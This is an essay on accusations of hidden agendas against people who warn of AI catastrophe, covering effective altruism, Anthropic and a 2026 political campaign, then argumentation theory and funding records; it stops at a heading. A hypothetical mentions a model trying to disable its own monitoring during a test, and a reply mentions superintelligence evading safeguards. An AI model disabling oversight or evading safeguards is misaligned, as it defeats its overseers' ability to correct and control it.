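# Accusations of hidden agendas against people who warn of AI catastrophe, and how to judge a speaker's credibility

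## What the accusation says and how it grew from 2023 to 2026

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence could cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. Many people disagree with them about the technology. A separate accusation is that they secretly serve a handful of rich donors, a philosophical movement, the Democratic Party, or an AI company that wants rules to cripple its rivals. This accusation began among technologists in 2023. By September 2026, the US president was calling the danger a hoax, and the Defense Department was posting slogans against a philanthropic movement.

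### The people and the terms

Safety advocates publicly argue that catastrophic AI risk is serious and call for limits or precautions. Sceptics publicly argue that the risk is unlikely, remote or overstated. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for the advocates. The division between advocates and sceptics does not match the one between the AI industry and its critics. The heads of the leading AI companies have warned about the systems they build, while some of those companies' harshest opponents regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

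Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm animal welfare were early causes. AI safety later became a major cause, especially among "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

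The same few donors recur in the accusations. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) lists Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. It also lists Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was among EA's most visible donors until FTX collapsed and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

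OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory. Nvidia, led by Jensen Huang, sells the chips that most of the industry runs on. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and attracts most of the suspicion. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei and its president is his sister Daniela. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is a leading proponent of EA, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

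### Five accusations and three questions

Critics tend to combine several charges. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) covers within a few paragraphs Anthropic's valuation, its hiring of former Biden officials, Moskovitz's grants for journalism, and what he calls the "bizarre, left-wing ideology" of EA. These are different claims and they need different evidence. Each raises three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the other two: whether the tie between the speaker and the interest exists, whether the speaker hid it, and whether it makes the warning false.

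The charge of commercial advantage is that AI companies talk up catastrophe because fear leads to rules that burden small firms more than large ones. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. AI companies do have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells AI, and its stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. That interest is not hidden, since a listed company must tell investors how it expects to make money. A company could, however, hide a difference between the law it requests in public and the law its lobbyists seek in private, and only lobbying records can settle whether it has. Profiting from a warning also doesn't make the warning false, just as the danger of fire is real even though smoke alarm companies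 profit from the fear of it.

Some critics allege that a few wealthy donors direct the warnings about AI by paying the researchers, think tanks and journalists who make them, so that voices which seem independent are not. Many funding ties do exist. Scribner notes that EA-linked groups have spent on AI safety for years, and that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave money to OpenAI itself in 2017. Coefficient Giving describes its AI programme on its own website, which weakens the claim that the funding is hidden, although someone who hears a grantee on the radio may never learn of the grant. To show that donors direct what recipients say, a critic needs evidence that the donor chose the conclusion, or that recipients changed their views after the money came. An alternative explanation is that donors who fear AI look for researchers who already fear it. Such selection matters to a listener because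 it increases the number of paid voices on one side, but it gives no reason to think that any of them is insincere.

Another accusation is that the warnings follow from an ideology the speakers conceal. The question of concealment is a reasonable one here. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and the AFP report counts Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. Both Amodeis now decline the EA label. That need not be concealment, particularly when the movement has no leader and no agreed boundary, but a listener may reasonably want to know the history.

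A longtermist worldview affects how much a catastrophe matters but not how likely it is, so it bears on only part of the warning. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the expected loss is 8,000 lives; if a hundred trillion possible future people also count, it is about 100 million. Someone who includes future people will demand precautions at odds that most governments would ignore, and critics are right to ask whether a given advocate reasons this way. But most of the prominent warnings don't rely on tiny odds. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, in 2027. If he is right, even a reader with no interest in the far future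 would care.

Critics raise career and fundraising incentives more often as an aside than as the main charge. They say that people who study AI risk for a living need AI to be risky. Practically everyone with a salary in the field has this incentive, and an employer's name is seldom a secret. But sceptics who sell AI products also have a living to protect, and so do the accusers. Torres (2026) asks for 97 more paid subscribers near the start of *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The writer who posts as DataRepublican also asks readers to pay in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, a hostile account of EA's network from the right. Both appeals are open, and neither is evidence of whether the article is accurate.

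The last charge is that the warnings serve a party or a foreign power. There is some evidence for the partisan version. Forlini cites a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum in which 70% of members leaned left, and Wilcox names two former Biden officials on Anthropic's policy staff. But a movement's average politics is weak evidence of what any one member wants from a warning, and the hires were public. The foreign version has less evidence behind it. According to ABC Color, President Trump has alleged a conspiracy against data centres that he says helps only China. Even if a policy would benefit China, that does not show that its supporters intend it to. The charge also fits Anthropic poorly, since one of Wilcox's own complaints is that Amodei has lobbied to keep advanced American chips out of China.

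### 2023: self-interest, and a critique from the left

The charge that warnings about AI serve commercial interests took shape in 2023, as the warnings reached the mainstream. That spring, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Soon afterwards, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded with an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between Baptists, who sincerely wanted alcohol banned, and bootleggers, who profited from the ban. He argued that AI's bootleggers were chief executives who would gain from a government-protected cartel, and that some of its apparent Baptists were paid to warn of catastrophe.

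Several prominent researchers joined in that autumn, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* collected their remarks. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, said that large technology companies that did not want to compete with open-source AI (models that anyone may download and adapt) were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the physicist Max Tegmark, a leading backer of the pause letter, of exploiting "preposterous" concerns. In the same dispute on X, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their own industry. Meta was then giving its models away, so the licensing rules under discussion threatened LeCun's employer as well.

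The milder version in the same article came from Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. He thought the advocates might be unintentionally helping big firms by arguing for rules that only those firms could afford to follow. TheWrap likewise allowed that the advocates may have reached their conclusions in good faith. Tan's point is about who gains from a policy, so it could be correct even if every advocate were honest and every warning were sound.

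A different critique came from the left in the same year. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL", which Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres treat these as overlapping subcultures that grew from shared traditions, several of which aim to remake human beings through technology. In their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, they argued that this lineage goes back to twentieth-century eugenics and that it drives the race to build human-level AI as much as it drives the fear of such AI.

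They object to the ideology itself and to its holders' neglect of other people, whereas Ng and Andreessen treat the ideology as a cover for market share. If they are right, a listener has grounds to distrust the advocates' priorities and their picture of a good future. But tracing the origins of the advocates' ideas does little to settle how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Torres has since become blunter. In September 2026 Torres called EA "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization", and warned that the company's going public would bring billions of dollars into the movement.

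### From a podcast to the Pentagon

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the Trump White House's AI "czar", brought the accusation of commercial motives into government. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he said that Amodei kept presenting legitimate concerns in their most sensational form, and that "there is an agenda here that people should be concerned about". He conceded that loss of control and mass unemployment were reasonable things to worry about, but said no evidence supported the level of alarm. In October 2025 he specified the agenda, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a plan for testing models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, as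 a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American licensing offices known for their long queues.

A run of events in September 2026 turned this quarrel into a campaign. On 8 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in a very widely shared post that he had resigned from Anthropic, and he called for a pause. According to DataRepublican, users on the right began within days to ask whether it was all orchestrated, traced the finances of non-profits such as METR, which tests AI companies' models, and repeatedly came across the words "effective altruism". That weekend Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in favour of slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk responded warmly.

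The administration responded at once. On Monday 14 September Trump told Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax", and on social media he likened fears about AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Sacks, no longer czar but still an adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations pressing for regulation that would handicap the United States. Scribner reported all this on 15 September. A day later, according to Mathur, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the promise that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gold (2026), in *Behind the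 Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because, he said, in both a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and the right to restrain everyone else.

On his podcast in 2025, Sacks had mostly accused one company of wanting to make money. In September 2026 officials were accusing a movement of holding alien beliefs, which were supposed to be enough to discredit its warning. The accusers also had interests at stake. Forlini points to the administration's fear of losing ground to China and its worry that slower AI development would bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. The Defense Department had also fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year. If undisclosed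 interests were enough to refute the warning, disclosed interests this large should carry some weight against the accusation.

### The September memo

The fullest statement of the ideological charge is a document that circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House and who drafted it with Trump in mind. People have often described the document loosely. AFP's November report, for example, called it "a White House memo", which is wrong if it means that White House staff wrote it.

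According to the author, EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", with machine minds next in line to displace Americans. (EA's interest in animal welfare extends to farmed shellfish.) The author names Dario Amodei among the people who built the EA network. Under the phrase "The Anthropic knot", the author adds his sister and her husband, who used to head a philanthropy that funded AI safety. The author then lists ideas likely to repel a conservative reader, including abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". Curi and Caputo note that the author does not directly tie these ideas to Amodei. The author also mentions Bankman-Fried without linking him to these ideas.

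Of the three questions, the memo is strongest on whether the ties exist, since the marriage and Karnofsky's career are both facts. It is weak evidence of concealment, because journalists had reported both long before. The parts that Axios published offer no evidence on whether the warning is true, because they cover whom the Amodeis know and not what an AI system can do.

A second document, easily confused with the first, followed within days. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reviewed a brief that Amodei's opponents were sending to the White House before he dined with Trump on 27 September. Like the first, it was not an internal White House document, and its origin was unclear. The brief focused on party loyalty, with allegations that Amodei had "deep Democratic ties" and a long record of attacking the president. It imitated Trump's style,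 including a capitalised "WRONG!" after one of Amodei's forecasts about jobs.

### What Anthropic and EA leaders replied

Anthropic's people have answered the ideological charge mainly by distancing themselves from effective altruism (EA). Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, has said that EA is "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. These replies dispute affiliation, where the critics have their best evidence, and they have persuaded few critics. They also omit the more useful answer, that the case for concern about AI would be no stronger or weaker if all these people had signed the EA pledge.

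AFP noted that the New York Post had called effective altruism (EA) a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "our ideas are just strange enough" for people to misread them honestly, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. He denied that EA and AI safety are the same thing, and said that global health and development had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it healthy that the movement has no spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". If records confirm Robinson's point about money, it counts against the idea that EA exists to promote fear of AI, but not against the narrower claim that EA donors fund a large share of the people who warn about AI.

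### Critics outside the Trump camp

People outside the Republican Party share the suspicion. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur who has money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous", and dismissed what they say about AI safety in ruder terms. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues from the left that effective altruism, especially in its longtermist form, gives the very rich moral permission to amass wealth, though it grants that this is untrue of many who take an interest in the movement. Huang and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, want a more optimistic public message about AI, which also serves their commercial interests.

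In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gave the most careful version of the commercial criticism made that autumn. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that nobody in that position should decide how fast everyone else may go. His objection supports rules that the companies do not write for themselves, which many safety advocates also want.

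Some of those advocates soon went further. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began trading, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition against the company's "safety" branding. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using that branding "to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and racing to build AI that improves itself. Tegmark signed, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI doom, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as Beff Jezos, also signed. Several signatories, including a co-founder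 of Hugging Face and a co-founder of xAI, have their own business interests in AI.

The coalition undercuts the assumption that anyone who warns about AI is working for Anthropic. People who think that AI may kill everyone are now accusing Anthropic of commercial self-interest, even though Trump's allies treat the company as their headquarters. They have one hard fact to work with, which is that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, as Mint reports it did in February 2026. They complain that the company takes the danger too lightly, while Sacks complains that it exaggerates the danger. Both can cite the same lobbying and the same share price, which suggests that we can learn little about the size of a risk from a speaker's motive.

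### December 2026

The argument was still going at the end of the year. On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, with five principles for AI legislation that include mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. Sacks replied that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking Congress for a threshold low enough to cover small firms, and that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", as quoted in a Korean report, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. By then Anthropic had also been accused of intending eventually to hand power over to AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the dispute in *AI #196* of his newsletter thezvi, thinks the company has no plan at all on this point. Amodei answered his accusers at length.

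Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, shows how far the combined accusation had gone by 1 December. It claims that the regulation Amodei wants would rely on institutions that Anthropic, its investors, Amodei's relatives and the EA movement "directly" control. Mother Jones's reporting a few weeks earlier was less dramatic. It described a small AI safety world that includes married couples, and critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when its access depends on the company's cooperation. That dependence is a real weakness in an evaluator and gives Anthropic leverage over METR's work, but it falls well short of showing that Anthropic runs METR, let alone a whole network of institutions.

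In the meantime, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 Senate seats and, on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 in the House. The people who ran the September campaign still control the White House and the Defense Department, but from 3 January 2027 their opponents will hold the power of subpoena. That power could make public the grant agreements and lobbying drafts that both sides now argue about after seeing only fragments, though it is unclear whether anyone will use it for that. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they intend to investigate. Its entries from 24 November to 1 December concern Nvidia and Huang, Google, and Department of Homeland Security technology contractors, and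 none concerns the funding of safety advocates or Anthropic's lobbying.

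## When a speaker's motives bear on whether a claim is true

If Congress did use its subpoenas, and every grant agreement and lobbying draft became public, listeners would learn who had paid whom and who had hidden it. They would still have to decide whether any of this was evidence that AI is less dangerous than the speaker had claimed. Philosophers who study everyday argument have written for decades about how a speaker's motives bear on the truth of a claim, mostly with examples about smoking, coal companies and war.

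### Attacks on interests, origins and the right to speak

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by attacking the person who made it. Douglas Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments* divides such attacks into five kinds: abuse, charges of inconsistency, charges of bias, "poisoning the well", and the retort that the critic is just as bad. The accusations against people who warn of AI catastrophe are mostly charges of bias. Introductory logic books would call them "circumstantial" ad hominems. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* summarises the textbooks as saying that such an argument "alleges some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind an opponent's position. Walton preferred to keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency.

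He reasoned that charges of inconsistency and bias are near opposites. Krabbe and Walton (1993) point out in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* that a charge of inconsistency is that someone's words clash with their conduct, whereas a charge of bias is that their words match their interests too well. Anthropic faces both charges, since Sacks says its warnings suit its business and the MisAnthropic coalition says it contradicts those warnings through its business.

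A speaker can face accusations whichever side she takes. In an example that Krabbe and Walton discuss, Wilma sits on the board of a coal company. If she says that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, critics will say that her ties to the company bias her. If she says that acid rain is serious, they will ask why she helps to cause it. The head of an AI company is in much the same position. Krabbe and Walton think it is reasonable to point out Wilma's directorship, particularly if she had not mentioned it, because this obliges her to support her claim with more than her word. But she must then have a chance to do so, for instance by citing an independent agency's investigation.

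Poisoning the well takes away a speaker's chance to be heard. According to Fallacy Files' *Poisoning the Well*, the phrase in this sense comes from John Henry Newman, who complained that his opponent Charles Kingsley had taught the public to distrust anything he might say in reply. Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, treats it as a tactic for silencing an opponent who has a right to be heard. Some of the September 2026 campaign came close to this. If critics dismiss warnings about AI from anyone in the effective altruism movement, and also treat giving such a warning as a sign of belonging to it, they can dismiss every warning without considering it.

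Kotzee (2010), in *Poisoning the well and epistemic privilege*, raises a difficulty for Walton's account. He uses a campus debate about affirmative action in South Africa to ask when a participant's background is relevant, since people who have suffered an injustice may know things about it that others do not. Something similar is true of employees at AI companies. Their stake in what people believe about their systems can make them less impartial, but they can also be better informed because they have worked with systems that outsiders have never seen.

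The genetic fallacy, a close relative of the ad hominem, is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Someone would commit it by taking Gebru and Torres's history of the advocates' ideas as proof that AI is safe. Arguments of this family can also be legitimate, as Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* points out. If a man expects a catastrophe in 2030 only because he read about it in a novel, learning this removes any reason to share his belief, although he could still turn out to be right.

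### When the speaker's word is part of the evidence

*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions to put to anyone who attacks a speaker in this way. Answering two of them would settle much of the quarrel about AI: whether the speaker's argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that this credibility is in doubt or that the claim is false.

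Walton's stock example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child replies, "So much for your argument against smoking!" The child may fairly wonder how seriously the parent takes the advice. But if the parent shows the child a diseased lung as evidence, the parent's smoking doesn't weaken that evidence. A court witness is different because the jury often has only the witness's word, so a lawyer may properly ask about past lies.

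Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, distinguishes an argument's premises from the inference that leads from them to its conclusion. We often accept premises on the speaker's word, and a vested interest is a good reason to stop doing that. Bondy doubts that it is ever a good reason to reject the inference, which we can examine for ourselves.

Most real warnings about AI combine testimony with argument. A company might report that its newest model tried to disable its own monitoring during an internal test, and conclude that governments should require such tests of everyone. Outsiders who cannot see the test have to take the report on trust, so the company's interests matter. But they can judge for themselves whether one such incident is enough to justify a law. If the company then releases the transcripts, or an independent evaluator repeats the test and gets the same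 result, outsiders need to rely much less on the company's honesty. The September memo about the Amodeis' family and friends could bear on the testimony in a warning like this, but not on the argument.

Promises are a special case because they are claims about the speaker's own future conduct. When a company says it will stop if its models become too dangerous, its incentives are direct evidence of what it will do. A critic who points to the company's financial incentives is then addressing the claim itself.

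### What a warning from an interested speaker is worth

A probability calculation with invented figures illustrates how much a motive should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn about it 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 300, and the expert warns in 180 of them. The danger is not real in the other 700, and the expert warns in 70 of those. So 180 of the 250 warnings are correct, and a listener who hears one should raise the estimate from 30% to 72%.

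If the expert instead has a strong motive to warn, they might do so 90% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 cases, there would be 270 correct warnings and 560 false alarms. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the danger only from 30% to about 32.5%.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
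|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 80% | 32.5% | 18% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |

If a critic exposes the speaker's motive, anyone who had trusted the speaker and raised their estimate of the danger's probability to 72% should therefore lower it to about 30%, where they began, but not to zero. The warning would be evidence against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was unreal, and a desire for money or influence does not usually have that effect. People who call the danger a hoax because Anthropic profits from it are mistakenly treating a motive as evidence against the danger. They need separate evidence that the danger is small.

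A warning's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. That ratio is six to one for the disinterested expert and barely more than one to one for the interested one. If a sincere believer would warn regardless of the evidence, his warning is as uninformative as a paid lobbyist's, even if he has never earned money from AI safety. This is the best version of the complaint about ideology. An advocate could answer it by naming systems that he examined and found safe, but not by proving that he is sincere.

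The same figures show why hiding a motive does harm. A listener who knows about the motive will discount the warning and stay near 30%, while one who doesn't will treat the speaker as disinterested and go to 72%. A disclosed motive can be just as strong, but the listener has a chance to correct for it.

If someone gains by warning, their silence is much more informative than their warning, and it should lower the estimate to about 18%. A warning from someone who loses by it should raise the estimate to 87%, on the figures in the last row, because such a person may keep quiet even when the danger is real but will rarely speak up when it is not. In practice, it is hard to know which row a speaker belongs in. An AI executive who calls for regulation could be in the second row if the rules would hurt rivals more, or in the third if they would mainly slow his own company down.

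### The same test for sceptics

Safety advocates also argue from motive. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists conflict of interest among the reasons people doubt that AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy argues that people whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He cites tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and oil companies that denied a link between fossil fuels and climate change. He also quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

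This argument has the same form and limits as Sacks's case against Anthropic. If we reverse the earlier figures, a sceptic with a motive to reassure might do so 90% of the time if the danger were unreal and 80% of the time if it were real. That reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is real only from 30% to about 28%. A disinterested sceptic who would offer reassurance 60% of the time if the danger were unreal and 10% of the time if it were real should lower it to about 7%. So Yampolskiy has a good reason to discount what industry sceptics say on their own authority, but their motives give him no reason to think the danger is real. Medical research showed that cigarettes cause cancer, and the companies' profits explain only why they denied it.

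Other entries on his list are more troubling. He discounts public intellectuals because they are not experts, most AI researchers because their expertise is in building AI and not in its safety, and members of sceptics' organisations because they are professionally inclined to doubt. Each point has some merit, but together they leave AI safety researchers as almost the only qualified judges, and many of them entered the field because they already took the danger seriously. This begins to look like poisoning the well. To his credit, Yampolskiy calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and answers their arguments one by one.

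Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less consistent in a follow-up survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023). They write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda, and they invite readers to consider the question on both sides. Yet in the introduction they promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper, makes the narrower complaint that an article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies that regulation could affect. If so, readers who didn't know about these affiliations were likely to trust the article too much. They should trust its authors' unsupported judgements less, but they still have to address its arguments.

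### Judging the arguments without the people

One way to avoid judging speakers' motives is to assess their arguments alone. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) take three arguments that sceptics make in the media, restate each as premises and a conclusion, and say that it matters little who made them. The question of who benefits comes up mainly in the first, the "Distraction Argument", the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is causing now.

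Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an accusation about motives as an argument about cause and effect. Its first premise is that talk of extinction from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. Its second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone.

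The researchers conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they allow that there may be some trade-offs. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the fear. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

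That verdict seems fair, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Newsom vetoed the bill, but legislators had already spent time on it and passed it. As a sign that companies care about present harms, Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and that the company took the feature offline. But how Google handled one embarrassment doesn't show what its lobbyists ask for. Swoboda and colleagues have shown that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that the critics are wrong.

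The other two arguments have almost nothing to do with motive. The first is that AI threatens us only through human failings, so we should work on those instead of studying scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may need to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter. The second is that humanity will have many chances to stop before disaster. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could get around any safeguard we tried after building it, and that before it is built, competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. This reply does appeal to motive, but appropriately, because they are predicting what companies will do.

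Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, is listed in the paper as working at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His employer has no bearing on whether a premise supports a conclusion. It could matter to the choice of arguments, because the authors say they *believe* these three are the most popular but give no count to support this. A reader who suspects that they left out a better argument for scepticism can look for one.

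### Why lay listeners still need to ask about motive

Most people cannot follow this advice very far. They have no access to the unreleased models, could not repeat the tests, and would struggle to tell a good technical argument from a bad one. Nor can they simply defer to the experts. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. These listeners have to rely on what others tell them for nearly everything. Krabbe and Walton accept that attacks on a speaker are often legitimate in these conditions, where hard evidence cannot decide the matter. A listener would be foolish to ignore either the speaker's competence or their motives.

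A speaker's motive is not enough reason to dismiss what they say. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Dismissing everyone with such ties would leave few academic computer scientists to consult.

Motives matter even when every speaker is honest, because they can also affect which speakers are heard. Suppose that ten disinterested researchers study a danger independently, each with the chances of warning shown in the first row of the table. A donor who fears the danger pays to publicise one who warns, and nobody hears about the others. At least one of the ten is practically certain to warn if the danger is real, but there is still a 65% chance of that if it isn't. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger is real,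 and who understands the arrangement, should raise that estimate to only about 40% on hearing the warning. One who takes the researcher for a random expert will raise it to 72%. With fifty researchers to choose from, the warning would be almost no evidence of danger. If the listener learned that the other nine of the original ten had looked and seen no reason to warn, the estimate should fall below 1%.

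Nobody in this story has lied, and the researcher may have done excellent work. A company could do the same in reverse by running ten safety tests and publishing the one its model passed. Checking the published test would not reveal the problem, because the test is sound. The company's interest gives an outsider reason to ask how many other tests it ran.

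## What funding records show about advocacy groups and their opponents

Donors can sway a debate by choosing whom the public hears, so it matters who pays the researchers, journalists and campaigners on each side of the debate about AI. In America, grant databases, non-profits' tax filings, lobbying reports and campaign-finance records help to show this. They are good evidence that money moved, but they rarely show what the donor wanted for it, and each has gaps that can help donors keep their giving private.

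### What the records leave out

Grant databases are voluntary, and a funder can leave a grant out of its own. Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, publishes many of its grants with dates and sums. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the same details for gifts it receives. Its *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026.

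Most American non-profits must file tax returns showing their income, their best-paid staff and the grants they made, often a year or more after the money moved. A private foundation must list its grants, but an ordinary charity need not tell the public who its donors are. Someone who uses a donor-advised fund gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go. The filings then show a grant from the sponsoring charity without naming the original donor.

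Companies and groups that lobby Congress report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took or what wording they asked for. If Anthropic lobbies on a bill, its reports will show that it did, but not whether Sacks is right that its lobbyists want a threshold low enough to catch small firms. Evidence of that could come from drafts or emails.

Campaign-finance records name the donors to a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The records reveal much less about 501(c)(4) groups, named after a section of the tax code, which may lobby freely and do some election work without naming their donors. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the public sees the group's name but not the names of its donors.

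A funding tie is published if the payer or recipient announced it, discoverable if an outsider can piece it together from filings and staff biographies, and concealed only if somebody took steps to keep it out of view. Asking just whether a tie was hidden misses these differences.

### The fellows in Washington

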